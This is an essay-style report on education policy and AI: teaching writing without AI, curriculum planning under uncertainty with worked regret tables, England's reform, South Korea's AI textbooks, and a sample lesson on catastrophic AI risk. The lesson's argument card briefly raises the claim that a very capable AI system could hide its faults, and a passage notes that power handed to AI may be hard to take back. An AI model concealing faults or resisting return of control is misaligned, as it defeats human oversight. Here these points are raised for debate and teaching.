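Writing lessons need a larger share of time without AI. A fourteen-year-old who writes an argument for closing a road to cars has to decide what they think, and may discover halfway through that one of their reasons is bad. AI can write a better essay, but then the pupil doesn't have to work out what they think. The pupil also can't check whether the essay reaches the conclusion they would have reached, as they could check a formula by trying a value such as 20 units.

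### If there is less paid work

Most of the arguments so far assume that pupils will need jobs. In *Education – And Its Limits*, a lecture at Gresham College, Susskind (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unemployment. In the first, jobs exist but people can't take them, often because they lack the skills. He expects this to be the main problem for now and thinks education is one of the best responses. In the second, there isn't enough work for everyone, and he thinks education is an ineffective response because training people for jobs doesn't create the jobs. Governments would then have to find other ways of giving people an income, and schools would need a purpose other than preparing pupils for work.

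Schools already have some aims besides preparing pupils for jobs. In 1918, the National Education Association, an American teachers' organisation, listed seven aims for secondary schools, including "worthy home-membership" and "worthy use of leisure". Hess cites the list as a warning because he thinks such aims push out academic content. But his defence of that content doesn't depend on jobs either, since he wants pupils to become thoughtful, independent adults whatever the workforce looks like. According to Klein, Susskind's earlier book *A World Without Work* describes a possible future in which the liberal arts become more important as machines take over many of today's tasks and people look for meaningful ways to spend their time. Less paid work would therefore strengthen the case for history and literature, and weaken the case for subjects that schools justify mainly by future earnings.

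Citizenship would matter more to people without jobs, because they could not strike or move to another employer and would depend on their votes for a share of what machines produce. Voters would also have to decide how much power to give AI. Gus Docker, who interviewed Susskind for the Future of Life Institute, points out that a society that hands its courts or armed forces to AI may find it hard to take them back. Voters can get advice from AI on such questions, but they need some knowledge of history and government to see why the advice might favour somebody.

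Judgement takes practice as well as knowledge. Susskind thinks moral limits on automation are already almost more important than technical ones, because people refuse to use AI for some things it could do. Somebody has to decide what those things are. Schools can let pupils make real decisions with modest consequences, such as how to spend a club's budget or settle a dispute between classmates, and experience the results. A pupil who always asks AI what to do may get better results as a teenager but reach adulthood with little practice at making decisions.

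Relationships may be the part of school that AI tutoring replaces least well. The OECD presented its workshop with an imaginary future in which AI manages a woman's diabetes and anxiety so well that she rarely needs medical staff. She still goes to a support group twice a month because the other members live with the same problems. A child who learned everything from an excellent AI tutor at home might know more than today's pupils but have little experience of getting along with people they didn't choose.

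Schools can also teach pupils things to do with their free time. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and people still play chess because they enjoy it. AI being better at such activities is no reason for schools to drop them. Gardner may be right that adults will be free to choose which intellectual work they do, but children can hardly choose astronomy or the violin if they have never tried it. If schools made everything optional from the start, children's choices would depend largely on what their parents know and can afford.

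## How can schools plan without knowing how fast AI will advance?

A school authority has to decide how much time to give AI before anyone knows what AI will be able to do when today's pupils leave school. Forecasters disagree by decades, and schools cannot wait for them to agree. Four methods can help. Expected value and minimax regret compare choices by how well they might turn out. Option value measures the benefit of being able to change course later. Scenario planning uses stories about different futures to uncover assumptions planners did not know they were making.

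In *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2023) criticises "incredible certitude", his term for analysts presenting fragile predictions as settled. A ministry that was sure AGI would arrive in 2029, or sure it would not arrive this century, might choose a curriculum that suits its forecast but not the world its pupils end up living in. It would also see little reason to run trials, because it would think it already knew the answer.

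### Three options, three futures

In an invented example, a ministry compares three options against three possible futures. AI may advance slowly, it may advance fast while people still do most paid work, or AI may do most paid work. Option A keeps the present curriculum. Option B moves a fifth of lesson hours to work with AI tools. Option C strengthens the basics and adds a short AI course that the ministry revises every two years. Each option gets invented scores out of 10 for how well it serves pupils.

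Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same future. If change is slow, A has the best score, 8, so B, which scores 5, has a regret of 3. The table gives each regret in brackets.

| Option | Slow change | Fast change, people still working | AI does most paid work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the curriculum | 8 (0) | 4 (4) | 4 (2) | 4 |
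| B: a fifth of hours on AI tools | 5 (3) | 8 (0) | 2 (4) | 4 |
| C: basics plus a short AI course | 7 (1) | 7 (1) | 6 (0) | 1 |

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is C. C is the best option in only one of the three futures, but it is close to the best in the other two.

To find an option's expected value, the ministry multiplies its score in each future by the probability of that future and adds up the results. If the three futures have chances of 50%, 35% and 15%, A gets 0.5 × 8 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 4, or 6.0. B gets 5.6 and C gets 6.85. The exact probabilities hardly matter with these scores, because a planner would prefer A only if they were more than two-thirds sure of slow change, and B only if they were more than two-thirds sure of fast change with people still working.

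Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why public bodies like minimax regret. Officials don't have to defend a probability for each future, and following a fixed procedure makes it harder to accuse them of favouritism. Minimax regret also avoids a weakness of the simpler worst-case rule, which picks the option that does best in its worst case. If every option does badly in one future, a tiny difference between them in that future can decide the choice. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with two futures and three choices, where costs ranged from 0 to 1. Minimax regret led to a slightly lower average cost, 0.329 compared with 0.343 for the worst-case rule.

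### When the timetable is full

Option C looks like the "no-regret strategy" that Susskind recommends, but "low-regret" would be more accurate. Even in the invented table, C has some regret in two of the three futures. A school with a full timetable can only add something by removing something else, and a pupil who would have loved the music lessons that AI lessons replaced has lost something in every future.

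C's regret depends on what the ministry removes. Suppose it adds the AI course and removes nothing, so teachers rush through fractions. If that overload cuts C's score under slow change from 7 to 3, its largest regret rises to 5, making C a worse choice than either A or B. Overload would probably lower C's other scores too, which would weaken the case for it further. C remains the best choice as long as its score under slow change stays above 4.

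England's draft curriculum, published at the end of November 2026, combines strong foundations in mathematics, reading, writing and speaking with lessons on AI and media across several subjects, according to the Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul to “equip young people for their fast-changing future”* (2026). FE News' *New Vocational GCSEs in AI, Engineering and Healthcare lead first Curriculum Overhaul* reports that the government will cut unnecessary content so that teachers can go deeper. But the reform also adds compulsory citizenship in primary schools, a new assessment of speaking, more financial education and some cosmology, so it is not yet clear whether teachers will have time to go deeper.

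In ITPro's *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul*, Matt Wrack, the leader of the teachers' union NASUWT, asks how schools will find the time when statutory requirements are "being increased rather than decreased". The government and the union could both be right, because individual subjects can lose content while the timetable as a whole gains it. The government could settle the question by publishing how many hours each year group needs for all compulsory content. If the total is more than schools have, England's reform is closer to the overloaded version of C.

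### How to rig a regret table

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody will choose can change which of the other options wins. This flaw matters whenever people with an interest in the result help draw up the options.

The overloaded version of C loses with a largest regret of 5. Someone now proposes option D, which prepares pupils almost entirely for life without jobs and scores 1, 1 and 10. D cannot win, but it raises the best score in the third future from 6 to 10, which adds 4 to every other option's regret there. The largest regrets are now 6 for A, 8 for B, 5 for C and 7 for D, so the overloaded C wins even though nobody has improved it. Anderson and Zachary warn that the method can be gamed in this way when a planner chooses between projects from several firms.

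The list of futures matters just as much. If the ministry drops D and also removes the future in which AI does most paid work, B becomes the best choice, with a largest regret of 3. An official who dismisses that future as science fiction therefore helps decide how pupils spend a fifth of their lessons.

A ministry can guard against this by publishing its options and futures before anyone scores them, and checking whether small changes would alter the winner. It can also use partial information about probabilities, as Anderson and Zachary suggest. For example, it might believe only that slow change is at least as likely as fast change with people still working, which is at least as likely as AI doing most paid work. Across all probabilities that fit this belief, the highest average regret is 2 for A, 3 for B and 5 for the overloaded C, so A wins. With the original scores, C's highest average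 regret is 1, so C still wins.

### Paying to keep a choice open

The calculations so far assume that the ministry decides only once. In practice, it can try something, learn from it and decide again. The value of being able to do so is called option value.

In another invented example, a ministry is considering a national AI tutoring programme that costs £100 million. The programme has a 50% chance of producing £250 million in benefits and otherwise produces none. Launching it everywhere at once would gain 0.5 × 250 − 100, or £25 million on average. A £5 million pilot would show whether the programme works, but the year's delay would reduce the possible benefits to £230 million. The ministry would pay for the full programme only if the pilot succeeded, so the average gain would be 0.5 × (230 − 100) − 5, or £60 million. The pilot is worth less if its results are misleading or if delay does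 more harm.

South Korea's AI textbooks show the risk of skipping a pilot. Parliament downgraded them to optional material after one term. *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds* (Hong, 2026) reports that the government spent 1.41 trillion won (about $900 million) on preparations between 2023 and 2025. State auditors found that the education ministry had skipped the pilot phase and issued certification notices before setting technical standards. In schools that adopted the textbooks, an average of 60% of pupils never logged in between March and May 2025, and only 8% used them on ten or more days. More than ten publishers are now suing the government for 200 billion won.

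A pilot in a few dozen schools could have revealed the low use for a small fraction of the money. The political crisis that began with the declaration of martial law in 2024 and ended in a change of president also contributed to the programme's failure. A pilot could not have prevented that crisis, but a government that had committed less would have had less to lose.

The value of keeping options open favours starting now with steps that are easy to reverse, rather than waiting. Pupils are already using chatbots, and a fourteen-year-old will have left school by the time a slow pilot produces results. England has given up some of this flexibility, because the government rejected a phased introduction of its new curriculum as too disruptive, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Curriculum and Assessment Review*. Phasing would have made schools run two curricula side by side for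 years, but they could have found mistakes with the first year groups before the rest started.

### The OECD's four scenarios

Scenario planning means testing a plan against several imagined futures without judging which is most likely. The OECD's *Back to the Future of Education* (2020) describes four futures for schooling up to about 2040. The last column applies these futures to option C from the invented example.

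| Scenario | Schools and teachers | Who has power | What would happen to option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling extended | Mass schooling continues, with fewer but well-trained teachers and more software | National authorities, with growing influence from international providers | It could work as planned |
| Education outsourced | Families turn to home-schooling, tutors and online platforms | Parents, employers and competing providers | The state could test basic skills but not set lesson hours |
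| Schools as learning hubs | Schools stay but share teaching with museums, libraries and local experts | Local communities | Its quality would vary from place to place |
| Learn-as-you-go | AI assistants guide learning, and the school system and teaching profession disappear | Unclear; control of data is crucial | It would have no timetable to fit into |

The OECD sets out four steps. Planners agree which policy to test, explore what life would be like in each scenario, ask what threats and strengths their own organisation would have there, and then return to the present to decide what to do. A ministry that tested option C this way would notice that the option depends on the state controlling the timetable. The ministry might then invest in good tests of unaided reading and mathematics, which would be useful whoever did the teaching.

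The OECD says it is a common mistake to argue about how probable each scenario is, because this draws attention away from the plan. Another is to look for ways to prevent an unwelcome scenario instead of working out how to cope if it happens anyway. A ministry can follow this advice and still use expected value, which requires probabilities, at a later stage. It can first use scenarios to find weaknesses and think of new options, then compare those options by expected value.

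There is little evidence that scenario planning improves schooling. In 2009, Finland began asking panels of experts about the future of learning, and the OECD reports that the issues they raised were closely connected to those in Finland's later curriculum reform. Singapore's government has used scenarios since the late 1980s. Neither example shows that pupils learned more as a result.

The four scenarios also predate ChatGPT. They differ mainly in how society organises education, and the OECD listed general AI among possible shocks, with "plausibility and impact still unknown". Schools can use the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) to plan for different speeds of AI progress. In two of its five scenarios, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In another two it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and in the fifth it beats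 experts at nearly all of them.

The two middle scenarios are the most useful for schools. AI is equally capable in both, but in "Augmented Growth" people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in "Transformation Economy" AI displaces workers on a large scale. So even a school that knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would not know what work its pupils would find.

### A plan for 2027 to 2030

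These methods suggest a plan that starts with cheap, useful steps and delays expensive ones until there is evidence. Its dates suit a country like England, where schools will start the new curriculum in September 2028 and the government has delayed publishing the final text from spring to summer 2027.

| Period | What the ministry and schools do |
|---|---|
| January–August 2027 | Decide what to remove from the timetable; test a sample of pupils without AI; write a short AI course |
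| September 2027–July 2029 | Teach the first version of the course; run pilots in randomly chosen schools |
| Summer 2029 | Revise the course; stop, extend or expand each pilot |
| 2030 | Compare the pilots with exam results and any PISA results on AI literacy; decide on larger changes |

Schools can start now by protecting time for reading, writing and mathematics without AI, and by testing those skills under supervision. They can also start the AI course now, which could take ten hours a year. That is 1% of lesson time in a school that teaches 25 hours a week for 40 weeks, compared with 20% for option B.

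Small pilots are worth running for AI tutors, new kinds of work placement, and exams with one paper that allows AI and one that does not. Pupils should take tests without AI at the end of each pilot and again a term later.

The ministry does not yet need to decide what share of lessons should use AI, which company should supply the tools, or which occupations to prepare young children for. Contracts that schools can cancel each year would let them change suppliers.

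Something important may happen between the two-yearly reviews, so the ministry should agree in advance which events would trigger an early one. The thresholds below are based on judgement, not research. Their main benefit is that officials who set them in 2027 will find it harder to explain away bad news in 2029.

| Event | What the review should decide |
|---|---|
| Pupils in a pilot score at least 0.1 standard deviations below the comparison group without AI | Whether to stop the pilot |
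| They score at least 0.1 above it two years running, and weaker pupils gain too | Whether to expand the pilot |
| Many schools fail to finish the compulsory reading or mathematics content | What else to remove |
| The employment gap for young people in AI-exposed jobs passes 30% (it was 19% in American payroll data in June 2026), or experienced workers develop a similar gap | Whether to expand work placements and change career advice |
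| The share of people aged 25 to 54 in paid work falls by five percentage points in two years while the economy grows | Whether schools should prepare pupils for a life with less paid work |
| The length of tasks that AI can complete fails to double in a year | Whether to postpone plans that assume fast change |

A trigger for rapid progress would be hard to set, so the last event is a sign of slowing progress instead. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimates that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. If that length keeps doubling roughly every three months, a trigger set at a working month (160 hours) would be reached in early 2027, before the plan had properly begun. Software tasks also differ from most of what schools teach, so the employment and learning triggers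 deserve more weight.

### Money, teachers and unequal access

A short course takes few teaching hours. In a hypothetical secondary school with 40 classes, ten hours for each class adds up to 400 hours a year, about half the load of a teacher who takes 20 lessons a week. If the course replaces other lessons, the school needs no extra teaching post. The larger costs are training, equipment and subscriptions, which are hard to predict. Before South Korea's textbooks reached schools, the National Assembly's researchers estimated that subscriptions would cost between 1.93 and 6.62 trillion won from 2025 to 2028. Wrack wants the English government to publish a costed plan that shows how much money schools will get, when, and for what.

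In some subjects, specialist teachers are harder to find than money. The Independent's *Government’s potential AI qualification ‘may face teacher shortage challenges’* reports that England recruited 37% of the trainee computer science teachers it wanted in 2024/25, though researchers expected that to rise to 79% the following year. A ten-hour course that history or science teachers can teach after a few days' training is therefore more realistic than a new qualification in every school.

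Each revision of the course also takes time from teachers, who are already about to rewrite their lessons. Because the publication date is later, they will have closer to three terms to prepare than the promised four. The government hopes to reduce their work with a digital curriculum and ready-made materials. The ministry could reduce it further by keeping the course's main ideas fixed and replacing only outdated examples, such as those about particular products.

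Pupils from poorer families could lose out if schools or parents have to pay for AI tools. Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* reports that when South Korea's AI textbooks lost their official status, state funding ended and schools had to cover the subscription costs. The article quotes a warning that pupils would find AI content only in private education. The ministry should pay for the tools in any pilot, and schools should use them in lesson time so that pupils do not need a device at home. Pilots also need to report results for weaker pupils separately, because stronger pupils gained more from the same AI in the Sierra Leone trial.

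### Who decides?

Elected politicians should decide in public what schooling is for and which subjects every child must study, because these are political choices. Teachers and subject specialists are better placed to choose examples and exercises, and they can do so without new legislation.

England already divides the work in this way to some extent. Ministers accepted or rejected the recommendations of an independent review, then appointed BCS, the professional body for computing, to lead the drafting of the new computing curriculum, according to BCS's announcement. BCS has the expertise, but computing specialists are likely to value computing highly, as historians value history, so somebody else should decide how many hours the subject gets. The public consultation that opened on 30 November 2026 covers the whole curriculum and the first group of new GCSEs, including computing and mathematics,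 according to The Key's *Curriculum and assessment review*. Parents and pupils can comment on the balance between subjects if they know about the consultation, though few young people answered the AILit consultation.

The body that watches the triggers should be independent of both the ministry and the companies that sell AI to schools, because either might prefer not to hear that a programme has failed. It should publish its findings every year, and ministers should have to reply. In *The US Government Has Been Advised to Be Prepared for AGI*, Bauschard urges every school to set up an "AGI Committee". But few schools have the staff to follow employment data and AI research, and thousands of committees would repeat the same work. Schools can contribute more by recording what only they can see, such as which topics teachers had to drop to make room for the AI course.

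## Should schools teach pupils about catastrophic AI risk?

Schools have good reason to spend a lesson or two on catastrophic AI risk with pupils of about fifteen, as long as the teacher doesn't try to persuade them that disaster is either likely or impossible. Official AI frameworks leave the subject out. The closest precedent is teaching about nuclear war. Those lessons made pupils better informed and probably more worried about war, but there is little sign that they made pupils more anxious in general.

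### What young people already think

Most British teenagers seem fairly calm about AI. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports a Survation poll for the BBC in which two-thirds said they were not worried about it. *How Well Are Schools Preparing Students for an AI-Driven World?* (Vilcarino, 2026) describes more worry among American teenagers, but the survey question was specifically about jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) asked American teenagers about AI's effect on society, and Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers the feelings of people aged 14 to 29. Reason's *84% of American Students Use AI* (2026) reports the gloomiest answers, which high-achieving students gave in a survey.

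| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survation, July 2026 | 2,087 people aged 13–18, UK | 28% worried about AI, 66% not |
| Junior Achievement/Ipsos, June 2026 | 1,005 people aged 13–17, US | 55% concerned about AI's effect on their job chances |
| Pew, autumn 2025 | 1,458 teenagers, US | Nearly a third expect a positive effect on society over 20 years, a quarter a negative one |
| Gallup, February–March 2026 | 1,572 people aged 14–29, US | 42% anxious, 31% angry, 22% excited, 18% hopeful |
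| National Society of High School Scholars, 2026 | 11,443 high-achieving students, US | 69% expect more harm than good to society over the next decade |

In the British poll, 46% of the worried teenagers, or only about 13% of all respondents, named jobs as a main concern. Far more were anxious about exams and grades. Walsh (2026) writes in Education Week that anxiety and anger about AI are growing among young Americans. But Gallup (2025) put the anxious share in the previous round at 41%, so anxiety had hardly changed.

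Some students are already acting on their expectations about AI. Gallup reports that 16% of 3,801 American college students surveyed in October 2025 said they had changed their main subject because of AI. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 70% of those studying technology had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing. The students came from an opt-in panel and were up to 59 years old, so the figures are a rough guide to what school leavers will do.

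None of these results measures fear of extinction, and all the surveys took place before the warnings of September 2026. Teachers therefore have to find out what their own pupils have heard.

### The case for a lesson, and the case against

If schools don't teach pupils about catastrophic AI risk, pupils will still hear about it, but from social media, news reports and chatbots. Schools left a similar gap in teaching about nuclear war in the 1980s. In a Stanford study of more than 950 Californian pupils, 45% named television as their most important source on world affairs and 10% named school, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Out of 5 Students Fear Nuclear War* (1986). Schell (1986), in *Nuclear Issues and Student Anxiety*, cites a survey from Burnaby, Canada, in which 75% of younger pupils said school had taught them little or nothing about nuclear war, and 83% thought it should teach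 them quite a bit or a lot.

Today's fifteen-year-olds will also be able to vote within three years. They may have to choose between candidates who want to ban superintelligence and candidates who want to build it first, and they can't choose sensibly if they think "superintelligence" is a new name for chatbots.

The most obvious objection is that the lessons could frighten children. A child can do very little about superintelligence, and a teacher can't honestly promise that everything will be fine. In 1985, the psychologist Joseph Adelson and the education scholar Chester Finn argued that nuclear lessons might create the anxiety they were supposed to relieve. They also thought the lessons recruited children to their teachers' politics. *The Scandal of Peace Education*, published in Commentary, drew on their work in a similar attack. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), Educators for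 Social Responsibility, a group that promoted nuclear education, replied that it wanted open discussion.

Persuasion could be a bigger danger with AI, because most pupils and many teachers are new to the arguments. Newcomers changed their minds most at the Harvard event where Nate Soares spoke. A teacher who has read one frightening book or dismissive column could easily pass on its conclusion as if experts agreed on it.

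A crowded timetable has room for one lesson on catastrophic AI risk, but not for a long unit. The nuclear course that Schell studied took ten 40-minute lessons, or nearly seven hours, which would use up most of a ten-hour AI course. A one-hour lesson would take up a tenth of that course and wouldn't add any time to the timetable.

### When should teachers say what is true?

Philosophers of education distinguish directive teaching, which aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, from non-directive teaching, which aims to help them understand the claim and leaves the verdict to them. Under Michael Hand's "epistemic criterion", teachers should teach a claim as true only if it is known to be true, and should treat it as open when reasonable people can still disagree. Hand defended the criterion again in *Revisited* (2025).

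*When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) rejects Hand's main arguments but keeps the rule for "momentous" claims, where a mistaken belief has serious consequences. *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (Tillson, 2023) adds that pupils' confidence in a claim should match the evidence for it, and that schools should choose topics on which a mistake would have serious consequences and pupils are otherwise unlikely to reach the right view. By that test, AI risk belongs in the curriculum even if the risk is small.

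The rule gives different answers for three claims that pupils are likely to meet.

Teachers should tell pupils that existing AI systems make errors, because this is settled. But the claim that AI will always make mistakes that people can spot is a forecast, and teachers should not present it as a fact.

Surveys of AI researchers establish that experts disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI, although the size of that risk is not settled. A pupil would be factually wrong to write either that scientists agree AI will kill everyone or that no serious scientist is worried. Tillson suggests that a practical test of directive teaching is what a teacher may mark as wrong, and a teacher could mark both of these claims wrong.

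Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction is an open question. If "likely" means a chance above 50%, the teacher can accurately report that most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 disagreed. But the survey only measured their opinions, and AI researchers have no track record of predicting catastrophes. The teacher shouldn't mark down a pupil for answering 2% or 40%. It is fair to ask a pupil who answers exactly 0% or 100% for reasons, because nobody has grounds for that certainty.

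Other philosophers think Hand's rule is too rigid. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy suggest that on political matters, teachers should sometimes ask whether a question is part of a real public debate. Whether to ban superintelligence is an open question on either test, because the answer depends on values as well as facts. A political test would be risky for the second claim, since a party could turn a fact about experts into an "open question" just by denying it. In *Teaching Controversial Issues*, Sætra (2019) argues that no single criterion suits every classroom.

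The American scholars Warnick and Smith defend "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher argues for a view while encouraging pupils to question it. That might work with confident eighteen-year-olds. With younger pupils who are new to the topic, a teacher would do better to keep their own estimate of the risk private at least until the pupils have settled on theirs. Tillson points out that "I believe" puts less pressure on a listener than a flat assertion, but pupils may still feel pressure to agree with the person who marks their work. In England, the law requires schools to present opposing views on political issues in a balanced way, which would apply to a proposed ban.

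### What happened when schools taught about nuclear war

Fear of nuclear war rose before most schools taught anything about it. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reviews annual surveys of at least 16,000 American pupils in their last year of school. Between 1976 and 1982, the share who expected nuclear or biological annihilation in their lifetime rose from 23% to 35% among boys and from 20% to 36% among girls. A supporter of nuclear courses wrote in Education Week (1983) that only a handful of people had ever taught one. So lessons can't have caused much of the increase.

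Schell's study is the most detailed early test of the lessons' effects. It compared classes of twelve-year-olds in Burnaby that took the ten-lesson course with similar classes that didn't, and analysed data from 138 pupils. The lessons covered conflict, Soviet children, nuclear weapons and what people could do for peace.

The pupils who took the course learned more and felt more able to help prevent a war. Their score for personal control rose by almost half a standard deviation, while the comparison group's score fell. Schell reports a marginal increase in general anxiety in the abstract, but counts a predicted decrease as confirmed in the results chapter. Either way, Schell considered the change too small to matter clinically, and scores stayed within the normal range.

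Pupils who took the course did worry more about war afterwards. The share who named it among their three greatest worries rose from 63% to 81%, compared with 57% to 59% in the other classes. Five weeks of lessons may simply have put war at the front of their minds, since more of them also named peace among their greatest hopes. But the share who reported no fear of nuclear war in the past month also fell, from 36% to 25%, while it rose from 31% to 58% among pupils who didn't take the course.

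In the same study, 8% of students felt fear about nuclear war at least weekly before a 13-week university course, and 53% did afterwards. Only 32 of the 80 students answered the second questionnaire, so the 53% represents fewer than 20 people. The students' general anxiety did not rise.

These results give the critics some support, but the children who worry most are not necessarily the ones doing badly. Beardslee describes a survey of 913 young Californians in which those most worried about nuclear war scored higher on self-esteem and adjustment, and were more hopeful that people could prevent it. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* found that concern about nuclear war and despair about it were barely related. Students who were more concerned tended to be more interested in government and more likely to believe that citizens can influence it. Schools could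 therefore reasonably accept some extra concern, but they should watch for despair.

Other studies of nuclear lessons found little emotional effect. Schell cites a one-day workshop for 72 pupils aged 13 to 18 that raised their factual knowledge without significantly changing their average anxiety. *Nuclear war anxiety and education* (Albert, 1989), an undergraduate thesis, compared pupils who had taken a nuclear class with pupils who hadn't, and generally found no difference in optimism, pessimism or powerlessness. Both studies were small, and neither rules out that some children were badly frightened.

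Littenberg-Tobias, Jordan and Bukzin (2026) ran the best-designed study, reported in *Nuclear Weapons and Security Policy*. They tested lessons from GBH, the American public broadcaster where they work. They randomly chose which of each teacher's classes used the materials, and matched before-and-after surveys for 267 pupils in 25 classes. After two to three weeks, pupils who used the materials had gained 0.80 standard deviations more in knowledge than the others and 0.33 more in confidence that they could speak up about nuclear policy, but they were no more likely to plan to do so. The surveys had no question about anxiety, so the study doesn't address the main objection.

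### What climate lessons add

In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. The survey can't show whether school lessons added to this worry or relieved it.

How teachers talk about the subject may matter. In a 2015 study of more than 600 Swedish high-school students, Maria Ojala found more constructive hope among those who said their teachers took negative feelings seriously and talked about solutions. Hopeful students may also describe their teachers more kindly, so this is only tentative evidence that such teaching makes students more hopeful.

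Climate lessons also show that presenting both sides can mislead pupils. In 2016, the political scientist Eric Plutzer and colleagues reported that 31% of American science teachers who covered climate change taught both the scientific consensus and the idea that many scientists blame natural causes. Plutzer says in Education Week's *5 Ways to Teach Climate Change and COVID-19 During Polarized Times* (2021) that teachers mostly choose to present "both sides" themselves and that open pressure is relatively rare. But a teacher who has learned to avoid false balance on climate might wrongly assume that experts also agree on the risk of human extinction from AI.

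Neither precedent fits AI very well. Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and scientists can measure the warming of the planet. Superintelligence doesn't exist, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone will build it and what it would do. Pupils also use AI every day, which may make the danger seem either absurd or much too close. A misleading lesson about AI could also affect decisions that a misleading lesson about missiles would not, because a pupil who expects AI to take most jobs may change subject at sixteen.

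### Who writes the materials?

When schools have no official lessons on a subject, outside groups tend to supply them. In the early 1980s, Ground Zero, which called itself nonpartisan, wrote a nuclear curriculum that the largest American teachers' union endorsed (Education Week, 1982). The Burnaby course came from Project Peace, which a local peace society had set up. Ten teachers volunteered to teach it, but three had to withdraw because their principals dropped the course after parents objected.

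AI safety materials have a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety, the American nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, offers a free textbook by its director, Dan Hendrycks, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. It clearly explains misuse, competitive races and loss of control, but it is written for university students and comes from people who consider the danger urgent. Leaf, a British programme, has run an online course for teenagers called Dilemmas and Dangers in AI, but pupils who apply for such a course are already unusually interested.

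Materials for ordinary classrooms mostly focus on present harms. MIT's Day of AI and the lessons from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, cover subjects such as bias, deepfakes and chatbots. OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced in 2024 that they would work together on AI guidelines and teaching materials. Companies that sell AI, like campaign groups, have reasons to prefer some topics to others.

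Every author has some stake in the debate, so schools can use texts from people who disagree and tell pupils who wrote each one and who paid for it. Extracts from Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI down and Philip Ball's attack on "apocalyptic AI fantasies" would make a good pair, because both can be cut to a page and the two writers disagree about the risk.

### A lesson for fifteen-year-olds

The following one-hour lesson is an invented example. It needs printed slips and extracts but no AI tools, and a history, science or computing teacher could run it.

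| Minutes | What pupils do |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Write down, anonymously, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with one reason |
| 5–20 | Trace a figure in a news report to its source |
| 20–30 | Answer one of two poll questions and compare the results |
| 30–45 | Argue an assigned side, then restate the other one |
| 45–55 | Revise the estimate and explain any change |
| 55–60 | Discuss what governments, researchers and voters can do |

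In the news exercise, pupils read the Scripps News report that misstated Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk, along with his original post. Once they have found the mistake, the teacher asks how Hubinger reached his estimate, and whether working at Anthropic makes him a better source on AI, on extinction or on what his colleagues think. The class then compares his estimate with the median from the 2023 survey.

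In the poll exercise, half the class say how concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. The other half rate the risk of human extinction from AI as high, moderate or low. In a class of 28, each pupil changes their group's result by 7 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the effect of the wording. The teacher also shows the American results, in which 73% were concerned and 33% saw a high risk, and asks pupils to write an accurate headline for each.

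Pupils then work in pairs, with one card each. One card summarises the argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk, including the claim that a very capable system could hide its faults. The other gives the main objections, including the claim that smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as a warning. Each pupil must restate the partner's argument until the partner agrees the summary is fair.

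Simple arithmetic helps pupils revise their estimates. Suppose a pupil first wrote 20%, then gives the argument's four claims probabilities of 70%, 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the earlier claims are true. These multiply to about 4%. She can lower her first estimate or decide that she was too doubtful about one of the claims. The teacher should add that 4% isn't necessarily the better estimate, because splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result.

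A stronger class could work out how much one piece of evidence should change their estimates. A pupil who starts with a 10% estimate of catastrophe has odds of 1 to 9. If he thinks the Hugging Face attack was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, his odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. If he thinks it was equally likely in both, his estimate should stay at 10%.

The teacher marks pupils' reasons and ignores their final estimates. Pupils who don't change their estimate can get full marks if they explain why the evidence didn't change their minds. Collecting the slips anonymously also lets the teacher see whether the lesson pushed the whole class in one direction, which would be a reason to review the cards.

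The last five minutes should cover work on the problem, such as outside testing, safety research and proposed laws, without telling pupils which law to support. The GBH pupils gained confidence from lessons that included examples of young people taking part in politics and a chance to make their own videos. The teacher should also tell pupils whom they can talk to if they are worried, and parents should see the materials beforehand.

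Schools could fill the gap in the nuclear research by choosing at random which classes take the lesson first, and surveying all the classes before the first lessons, a week later and a month later. The survey should cover knowledge, worry about AI, general anxiety and hopelessness, because an average increase in worry could hide a few pupils in distress.
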